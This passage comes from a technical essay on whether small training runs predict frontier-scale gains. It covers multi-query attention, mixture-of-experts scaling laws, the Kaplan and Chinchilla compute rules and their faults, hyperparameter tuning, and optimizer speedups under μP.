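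A bigger problem is that the last two columns contradict each other. The paper defines the gain as the baseline's total training steps divided by the steps a new method needs to reach the baseline's final loss. Any method that gets below that loss must therefore have a gain of at least 1. Sparse attention got 3.5% below it, yet its listed gain is 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly useful between the two sizes, which would be stronger evidence of compute-dependence than the paper claims. The table alone doesn't show which column is wrong.

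Multi-query attention is meant to make generation more efficient, but the tests did not measure efficiency. A commenter on Josephson's article objected that the method was never meant to lower the loss. Comparing losses can detect only the small reduction in quality it causes, so the tests measured the wrong thing.

### Working out the memory saving

The commenter also argued that the benefit of multi-query attention in large models follows from first principles. The cache holds one key and one value per token for every layer and every separate set of keys and values. At two bytes per number, its size per token is

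$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{sets of keys and values}\times\text{numbers per head}\times 2\ \text{bytes}.$$

The small model below is Shazeer's language model, which has 6 layers and 8 attention heads of dimension 128. The large model is a hypothetical example with 80 layers, 64 heads of the same dimension and about 64 billion parameters.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in memory | 0.38 GB | 129 GB |
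| Cache per token, separate keys and values | 25 kB | 2.6 MB |
| Cache per token, shared | 3.1 kB | 41 kB |
| Length of passage | 256 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Cache per passage, separate | 6.3 MB | 84 GB |
| Cache per passage, shared | 0.8 MB | 1.3 GB |

To generate the next token, the chips read the parameters once, plus the cache of every passage in progress. With one passage, sharing keys and values across attention heads reduces the data read by only about 1% in the small model, but by about 39% in the large one, from 213 to 130 GB. With 16 passages, it reduces the large model's total from about 1,470 to 150 GB.

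So the benefit grows with scale, as Josephson says, but anyone who knew the large model's dimensions could have predicted that without training it. The benefit was also visible in small models. Shazeer measured the twelvefold speedup in one of the first small-scale tests, although Josephson quotes his team's statement that the benefits were not immediately apparent at that scale. Shazeer was generating 1,024 passages at once, and at that number the small model's cache is much larger than its parameters.

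Developers can't use arithmetic to predict how much quality a large model loses when all its heads share keys and values. They later adopted a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. *GQA* (2023) reports that using eight groups instead of one increases generation time only modestly. In the invented large model, eight groups would need a 10 GB cache per passage, an eighth of the original size.

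### Why one study found that the benefit of experts shrinks

Small-scale evidence on mixture-of-experts was more confusing. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with three routing methods and up to 512 experts. Leaving aside a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, they fitted

$$\log L = a\log N + b\log E + c\,\log N\,\log E + d,$$

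where $N$ is the number of parameters that each token uses and $E$ is the number of experts. A negative $b$ means that more experts lower the loss, and a positive $c$ means that they help less as the model grows. The benefit disappears when $\log N=-b/c$. For the best routing method, $b=-0.108$ and $c=0.009$, which puts the cutoff near $10^{12}$ parameters (937 billion before rounding). The other two methods had cutoffs of about 85 billion.

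A developer who relied on this fit would have expected mixture-of-experts to lose its advantage in very large models. But Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so their largest, with 200 billion parameters in total, had less than one training token per parameter. They warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the amount of data and would probably rise with more of it. Shazeer and colleagues had already found a hint of this in 2017, when extra experts helped more after 100 billion words of training than after 10 billion.

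Later studies let the data grow along with the model, as developers do in practice. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the efficiency gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models widens as model size and training budget increase. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula for the compute-equivalent gain itself:

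$$f=\hat{A}^{\,1.23\,-\,0.0761\log C\,+\,0.0167(\log G)^2\,-\,0.117\log G}$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is about 0.016 more than the fraction of experts that each token uses, and $G$ is higher when the experts are smaller and more numerous. The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for $C$ and base 2 for $G$ reproduce its predictions. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts per token, with $G=12$, the formula gives these gains:

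| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2.9 |
| $10^{20}$ | 4.6 |
| $10^{22}$ | 7.2 |
| $10^{24}$ | 12 |
| $10^{26}$ | 18 |

The experiments on model design stopped at $3\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. To test the prediction for $10^{22}$, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.855 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. If the gain had stayed at 4.6, its value at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the mixture-of-experts model would have matched a dense model with only about 3.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the gain keeps growing up to about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, but the last two rows of the table are pure extrapolation.

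The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Forethought cites a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOPs from Krajewski and colleagues, more than four times the value in the table. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies vary only the experts and keep attention and the other layers fixed, so they may not have found the best version of each design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents, in which case the gain would be scale-invariant.

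The later studies corrected the 2022 forecast by varying the amount of data, not by using larger runs. Each of Clark's models with 870 million parameters per token took about $7\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, more than twice the largest budget in Tian's design experiments.

### How much compute other innovations used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the total compute used for the experiments in each original publication. Barnett concludes that about half of these innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

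The share depends on what counts as an innovation. Thirteen of the 36 are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, such as splitting a model across chips. A developer has to check that these run faster on a large cluster, but there is no doubt about whether they will improve the loss. Counting from Barnett's list with and without them gives:

| Cap on total compute (FLOPs) | Allowed, of all 36 | Allowed, of the other 23 |
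|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 11 | 2 |
| $10^{20}$ | 14 | 5 |
| $10^{21}$ | 18 | 7 |
| $10^{22}$ | 24 | 12 |
| $10^{23}$ | 29 | 16 |

At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the allowed share falls from half to less than a third when the list is limited to ideas that small runs might misjudge. However, Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would have designed experiments that used less of it, so the discoveries needed less compute than was actually used. The totals also leave out failed attempts and any later tests at larger scale.

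Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of compute to discover, the amount used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This could mean that the remaining ideas are harder to test, or that researchers have more chips.

The list also dates some ideas by their latest version. Mixture-of-experts appears as DeepSeek's 2024 design, at $1.2\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, more than 10,000 times as much as any of the 2017 language-model runs whose compute could be worked out above. Multi-query attention is missing, but the list includes two of its successors. Grouped-query attention is listed at $1.9\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which also shrinks the cache, at $1.6\times10^{23}$.

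### Discovery, validation and refinement

The evidence on discovery favors the commenter, because the transformer and multi-query attention did not need large runs by today's standards. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took a total of about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. Each of Shazeer's language models, with and without multi-query attention, took about $10^{19}$. One H100 could do either amount of arithmetic in less than a day.

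The transformer and mixture-of-experts also did not need especially large runs by the standards of their time. The high-capacity mixture-of-experts model that used the least compute in 2017 took less than a tenth of the compute of the LSTM it beat. The larger of the original transformers used about a fiftieth of the compute of its strongest rival, an ensemble of several models. But these models were still far closer in compute to their rivals than a run of $10^{19}$ FLOPs is to today's frontier, so this history is weak evidence that researchers can find the next such idea in runs ten million times smaller than the frontier. Replying to Tom Davidson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, Josephson says that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

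Validation is less clear-cut. Validating multi-query attention took a calculation and a check on quality. For mixture-of-experts, a well-designed series of small runs predicted the gain at a larger scale, but the earlier series had suggested the opposite, and a larger test was needed to confirm which forecast was right. That test used about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, mostly for the dense model, which is a lot for an academic group but less than a thousandth of the compute in a frontier run.

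Josephson's claim is strongest for refinement, since several of the versions in current use came from experiments totaling more than $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Even so, small runs could have found some of the improvements. In Tian's formula, changing $G$ from 2 to 12 makes the model about 1.4 times as efficient at every budget, so a developer could find that improvement with little compute. The best values of other settings change with scale. The best share of always-active experts among those in use was about 17% at lower budgets and 8% above $10^{20}$ FLOPs, though Tian and colleagues found that this choice mattered much less than the fraction of experts used.

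All of this evidence suffers from survivorship bias, because it comes from ideas that succeeded. Suppose 100 ideas look good in small runs and only 10 still help at frontier scale. A historian who studied those 10 would find that all of them had looked good in small runs, even though a good small result had only a 10% chance of holding up. The record also omits ideas that looked bad in small models but would have helped large ones, since nobody had a reason to scale them up. The three advances in this dispute also had unusually large effects, even for successful ideas. The transformer and mixture-of-experts greatly reduced loss, and multi-query attention made generation many times faster, so all three were easier to spot in a small, noisy test than an improvement of 10 or 20% would be.

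## The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, a wrong extrapolation from small models

Small runs can also mislead developers about how to use a design they have already chosen. In the early 2020s several companies built language models that were too big for the amount of training text, partly because of a rule fitted to much smaller models. Other researchers later repeated the small runs and found what had gone wrong, so this case is unusually good evidence on whether better experiments at the same scale would have given the right answer.

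### Two rules for dividing a training budget

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. If the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{a}$, the best number of tokens grows as $C^{1-a}$.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues put $a$ at 0.73, based on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan's team suggested that big models might matter more than big data. The rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on no more text than GPT-3.

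Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule had to fail eventually. It increases the amount of training text so slowly as compute grows that, at some budget, the predicted loss is lower than that amount of text allows. They estimated that this would happen at about $9\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. By 2021, Gopher had been trained with $5.8\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, which is within that range.

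Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the Kaplan rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated $a$ in three ways. In the most direct, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. This gave an $a$ of 0.49, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

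According to the new fits, the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. This was also an extrapolation, since Gopher had used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other task the team tried. It had a different optimizer and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, but those changes are unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

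### What the wrong split cost

A formula from the Chinchilla work gives a rough idea of the waste. It adds a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for having too little text to the irreducible loss:

$$L(N,D)=1.817+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

These constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis that questioned the confidence intervals in the original fit. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculate that they imply an $a$ of 0.51. Applying the formula to three large models of the period gives:

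| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Best split of the same compute | Compute used, as a multiple of the least that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 53 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 67 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 89 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 2.9 |

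By this estimate, half of Gopher's compute was wasted. The multiples are approximate, because one formula has to fit models that differ in data and design, and researchers are still revising it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that extrapolates with smaller errors in most cases.

The waste grows with compute. According to the formula, a developer who finds the right split at one budget and then follows the 0.73 rule uses 1.1 times the necessary compute at ten times that budget, 1.4 times at a hundred, 2.2 times at a thousand and 3.8 times at ten thousand. A test at ten times the starting budget would barely reveal the mistake. If the starting budget were $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the loss at $10^{20}$ would be only about 0.5% too high, and a poorly chosen learning rate can raise it by more. The better rule is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and Gundlach and colleagues count it as one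 of the two such improvements that account for most of the historical gain they estimate.

Oversized models also take more computation to run. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needs about a quarter of the computation for each token it generates. Many developers now deliberately go past the Chinchilla ratio, training a smaller model on more text. They accept less efficient training in return for a model that takes less computation to run.

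### Three faults that distorted the smallest models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to learning rate schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

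Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters, first in a close imitation of the 2020 setup and then with one correction after another. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Experiment | Exponent $a$ | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
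|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the output layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Adapting other settings to each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the reduced figure, getting 0.717, by tuning the settings but reintroducing the first two faults.

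The first error was in how Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's size. They left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the network's final numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They did this because the losses of shallow and deep models then fell on one clean trend. But the output layer does a lot of computation, and leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90% in the smallest.

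Pearce and Song used algebra to work out the effect of the counting rule. In the Chinchilla models, the total number of parameters is close to $N+47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$, where $N$ leaves out the vocabulary tables. When $N$ grows tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the whole model grows only 3.5-fold, from 5.7 million to 20 million parameters, but it grows 9.6-fold when $N$ goes from 1 billion to 10 billion. Leaving out the tables therefore makes small models appear to grow much faster than they do. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of $N$, generated artificial results for the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and fitted a power law to them. The fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used, although the underlying formula implied about 0.5.

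They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables.

The second fault was the warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At low compute budgets, that was at least as much text as the best run should have used in total. Small models had to train longer to finish the warmup, so they appeared to need a lot of text. At higher budgets the warmup mattered less and the best amount of text rose only slowly, which made it look as if extra compute should go mainly into larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

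The third fault was using the same hyperparameters for every model size. With the 2020 batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates during training. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models with 5 to 108 million parameters, then used the resulting trends to set both for every size. Small batches also needed a different value of $\beta_2$, which controls how much the optimizer smooths its estimates over time. This tuning lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497 without any learning-rate decay. The counting and warmup corrections had lowered it by 0.13 and 0.10, so the three faults mattered about equally on this dataset.

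All three faults are less serious in larger models. The output layer becomes a small part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the batch size matters less. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each improved the loss by as much as 0.5 at the lowest budgets, but by very little at the highest. The same careless procedure would therefore have given a better answer at larger scale.

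The losses alone gave little sign of the problem because two errors nearly cancelled. The poor settings made the loss too high, and leaving the output layer out of the count made the compute look too low. As a result, the flawed experiment and the fully corrected one gave almost the same curve of loss against compute, even though they recommended very different models.

### Whether small runs could have given the right rule

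Better small runs would probably have been enough to avoid the wrong extrapolation. At Chinchilla's budget, the corrected fit gives an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, although no run behind the fit used more than $2.6\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's compute. The scaling experiment and the search for settings together used about $3.6\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly 1/1,600 of Gopher's compute.

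However, Porian and colleagues were looking for faults that would explain a known difference, and a team in 2020 would not have known when to stop correcting. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends, which could have biased their results toward that rule. They argue that the effect is small, partly because the original settings already favored longer runs in small models.

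How well the loss curve extrapolated would have been a useful clue for a team that didn't know the answer. The loss followed a predictable curve, and extrapolated well, only in the experiment with tuned settings. Porian and colleagues suggest treating a predictable trend as a sign that the settings are close to optimal. They tested their own trend by training a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss matched their prediction.

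### How much tuning small models need

By 2026 many researchers distrusted scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues argue that such laws can be accurate and that most studies tune their small models far too little.

They trained between 826 and 934 models at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. For each model, they drew the values of seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They fitted a scaling law to the best losses at those sizes, used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to guide their choices, and kept models with 268 million for the final test.

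To find out how much of this search was necessary, they refitted the law using fewer combinations per size. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Researchers who tried only 16 combinations could easily have concluded that models this small don't follow scaling laws at all.

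Other improvements made the law more precise, but it was visible without them. Choosing the best combination separately for each amount of training text halved the squared error on the largest models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut that error by 98%. Porian and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate hardly changed the best split between model size and text, but it evidently matters much more for predicting the loss.

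Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that all of them gave reasonable scaling laws. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result because the two studies measured different things. A formula can predict loss well under several counting rules even if the exponent for the best model size varies greatly between them.

Small models need so much tuning because good combinations are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such combination about 28% of the time in the smaller model and 73% of the time in the larger one. Even these combinations may not be good enough for comparing methods, because 0.1 bits per character equals about 0.3 in loss per token, far more than most new methods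 gain.

The number of hyperparameters that matter also falls as models grow. Near the best combination, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If $\gamma$ independent directions matter, the share of combinations whose loss is within a small gap $g$ of the best is proportional to $g^{\gamma/2}$. The best of $M$ random tries will typically fall in the top $1/M$ of combinations, so the remaining gap shrinks as

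$$g\propto M^{-2/\gamma}.$$

In a worked example, Lourie and colleagues calculate that 100 tries with two important directions leave the same gap as 14 tries with one, or 858 with three. Their estimates of this number of directions, $\gamma$, fell toward one in the larger models. The calculation ignores random variation between runs, but it explains why a search long enough for a large model can be far too short for a small one.

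### Pre-norm and post-norm as a test case

Lourie and colleagues then tried their approach on the dispute between pre-norm, which normalizes before each layer's main computation, and post-norm, which normalizes after it. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm and needed careful tuning. Other researchers introduced pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. Most of the field accepted pre-norm after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

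For the new comparison, the team varied the models' training settings and their shape, from 2 to 48 layers. The last column converts the runs into compute, using the team's figures for how many small runs equal one run with a billion parameters.

| Parameters | Pre-norm combinations | Post-norm combinations | Compute, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 0.63 |
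| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.0 |

The total compute was equivalent to about 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model. Most of it went to checking the forecast at 134 million parameters, and the runs used to fit the two laws took less than one billion-parameter run. With the same total, a team training only billion-parameter models could have tried just two combinations for each design. Even if 28.1% of random combinations were good, as at 134 million parameters, the team would have had only about an even chance of finding a good one for a given design in two tries.

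Before comparing the laws, the team checked whether each design's best losses were distributed as they should be near a true optimum. They were for both designs, though over a smaller range for post-norm. As models grew, the pre-norm losses bunched close to the best value, while many post-norm runs stayed at a clearly worse loss, even at 134 million parameters. On several benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar accuracy regardless of design, so loss was a fair basis for comparison. Pre-norm scaled better over the range of sizes tested, although post-norm got four times as many tries at the two smaller sizes.

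That is good evidence for pre-norm in models with 4 to 134 million parameters, but weaker evidence about frontier models, partly because the smallest models have so few of their parameters in the layers that the two designs arrange differently. The output layer holds about 93% of the parameters the team counts in its standard 4-million-parameter model, and still about 60% at 34 million.

The fitted laws are also unreliable far from the data. Laws fitted to different samples of runs from the same small models agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each sample gave a different irreducible loss. This is why post-norm wins the long-range forecast only if each design is fitted with its own irreducible loss.

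Errors at some model sizes distort a forecast more than errors at others. In a simplified calculation with four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the same amount. An error at the smallest size shifts it by half as much in the opposite direction, and an error at the second size has no effect. Lourie and colleagues therefore suggest doing many runs at the smallest size, where each takes little compute, but spending most of the compute at the largest. They haven't yet tested this plan.

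Their other main argument for pre-norm is that post-norm was harder to tune at every size, up to 134 million parameters. But they also found that models become easier to tune as they grow, so difficulty in a small model is a doubtful reason to reject a design meant for a large one. The argument is more convincing here because post-norm's difficulty persisted as the models grew, but the same reasoning could lead researchers to reject a design whose problems disappear at larger sizes.

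The method applies only to changes in the model, because a change of training data can change how loss relates to ability. Its only test was on a question whose answer the team already knew. None of the team's checks had a fixed threshold for rejecting a design, and one of the two long-range forecasts favored post-norm. Researchers working on the question in 2018 might have looked at the same results and decided they needed a larger run.

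## New optimizers and whether their speedup disappears with size

Much of the argument over optimizers has also depended on tuning. In late 2025, two research groups published tests of several of the same new optimizers on models with the same widths and depths. One found that the speedup over the standard method had nearly disappeared by about a billion parameters, while the other found about the same speedup at every size. If the first group is right, these optimizers would speed up the training of a frontier model much less than they speed up small runs. But if the second is right, the decline came from poorly chosen settings in the first group's larger models.

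### How the new optimizers differ from AdamW

After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer converts the gradient into an update. AdamW, the usual choice for nearly a decade, keeps two running averages for each parameter $w$: the average gradient $m$ and the average squared gradient $v$. Its update is

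$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda w,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters steps of similar size, whether their gradients are usually large or small. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at every step.

AdamW handles each parameter separately, but most parameters in a transformer belong to matrices. A gradient matrix can be written as $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, a combination of independent directions whose strengths are listed in $\Sigma$. A few strong directions tend to dominate. Muon averages recent gradients and sets all the strengths of the result to about 1, leaving $UV^\top$, so the weaker directions count as much as the strong ones. Computing $UV^\top$ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with several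 rounds of matrix multiplication.

Shampoo keeps running averages of how the gradient's rows vary together and how its columns do, and uses them to make the update's size more even across directions. If it used only the current gradient instead of these averages, its update would be the same as Muon's. SOAP uses similar averages to rotate the gradient into coordinates where the rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, makes an Adam update there, and rotates the result back.

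### A speedup that fell from 1.4 to 1.1

Papers have often claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) traced many of these claims to weak baselines. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. In a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only that recipe's peak learning rate made AdamW nearly twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have beaten the old settings by nearly as much without being any better than AdamW with a well-chosen learning rate.

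A baseline can be weak even when its learning rate has been tuned. Sophia, another new optimizer, was originally compared against AdamW with a tuned learning rate, but the code did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

For their own comparison, they trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter). They tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in three phases. In the first, they took six combinations of model size and data and changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. In the second, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best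 values had differed between those combinations, using six more combinations. In the third, they fitted formulas to the best values and used the formulas to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

The study measured speedup by dividing the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the number the new optimizer used. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so this ratio is a compute-equivalent gain, ignoring the optimizer's own calculations. The best matrix-based optimizers achieved a speedup of about 1.4 in the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that by 7 billion parameters Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW when trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

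The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but SOAP and a similar optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. The ranking could change during training too, because the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell near the end. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

At an exponent of 0.05, a 1.4x speedup lowers the loss by about 1.7%, and a 1.1x speedup lowers it by about 0.5%. The dispute is therefore over a difference of about 1.2% in the larger models' loss, which poorly chosen settings could easily produce.

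### Why the right settings change with width

Qiu and colleagues suspected this. Developers often tune a small model and use rules to carry its settings over to a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. The best-known set of rules is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which Qiu and colleagues worked out for Muon, SOAP and several versions of Shampoo.

μP rests on the requirement that each update should change a layer's outputs by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. If the change grew with width, wide models would become unstable, and if it shrank, their layers would hardly learn.

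Suppose a layer multiplies a list $x$ of $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs by a matrix to produce $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs. An optimizer that changes the matrix by $\eta Q$ changes the outputs for another input list $x'$ by $\eta Qx'$. The task is to choose $\eta$ so that the typical entry of $\eta Qx'$ stays the same size as the layer gets wider.

The gradient of a layer's weights from one training example is $G=\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Under μP's rules for the initial weights, the entries of $x$ are typically of size 1 and those of $\delta$ of size $1/d_{\text{out}}$. Different inputs $x$ and $x'$ to the same layer are correlated, so the $d_{\text{in}}$ terms in $x^\top x'$ mostly add up instead of cancelling, and their sum is proportional to $d_{\text{in}}$.

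On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, so every entry of $Q$ is 1 or −1. Each output then changes by a sum of $d_{\text{in}}$ correlated terms, which is proportional to $\eta d_{\text{in}}$. To keep this change constant as $d_{\text{in}}$ grows, the learning rate $\eta$ has to be proportional to $1/d_{\text{in}}$.

Muon replaces $\delta x^\top$ with $\delta x^\top/(\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$, where the length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}}$ and $\lVert x\rVert$ is about $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. The typical entry of $Qx'$ is therefore

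$$\frac{\delta\,(x^\top x')}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}\;\sim\;\frac{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}},$$

and Muon's learning rate has to be proportional to $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. In most layers the numbers of inputs and outputs grow together, so this ratio doesn't change. When a model becomes three times as wide, its developer should cut Adam's learning rate to a third in those layers but leave Muon's alone.

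Weight decay needs a separate scaling rule, which comes from experiments rather than from the theory. Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step should be proportional to 1/width. This fraction is $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. With AdamW, $\eta$ already falls with width, so developers can keep $\lambda$ constant, as is common. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall, so they have to reduce $\lambda$. If they tripled a Muon model's width and kept $\lambda$ constant, weight decay would be three times as strong as it should be.

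μP is only approximate for real models because it assumes that width grows without limit while the batch size and number of steps stay fixed. In tests at widths from 128 to 4,096, it worked better than using one learning rate for every width, but the best learning rate still changed with width for some optimizers. For SOAP, the outputs did not change by a constant amount even early in training. Splitting each matrix into fixed-size blocks corrected most of these problems.

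### A steady speedup with better settings

Qiu and colleagues then trained models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models. They give the sizes as 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters because they also count the vocabulary tables. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, used their rules to choose the settings for the larger ones, and trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all had a gain of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size.

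The gain depended on how the team set the learning rate and weight decay as the models grew. When they kept both the same at every size, the gain shrank quickly. When they reduced both for Muon in proportion to width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to the figure that Wen and colleagues had measured. Doubling and halving the larger models' learning rate and weight decay didn't help any of the four optimizers, so a badly tuned AdamW is unlikely to explain the steady gain.

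A similar mistake may explain the earlier decline. Wen and colleagues concluded from their smaller models that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning as model or data size changed, so their procedure had no rule for reducing $\lambda$. Only for AdamW did they check their formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Their largest Muon models may therefore have been less well tuned than their largest AdamW models. This is only an inference from the two procedures. The studies also differed in their data and batch sizes, although Qiu and colleagues' smaller batches should have made the matrix-based optimizers look worse.

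Both studies cover only a threefold range of width, from 512 to 1,536. Qiu and colleagues warn that their learning-rate rule may need a correction when width changes more than tenfold, as it would between these models and a frontier model.

### Batch size and the order of the optimizers

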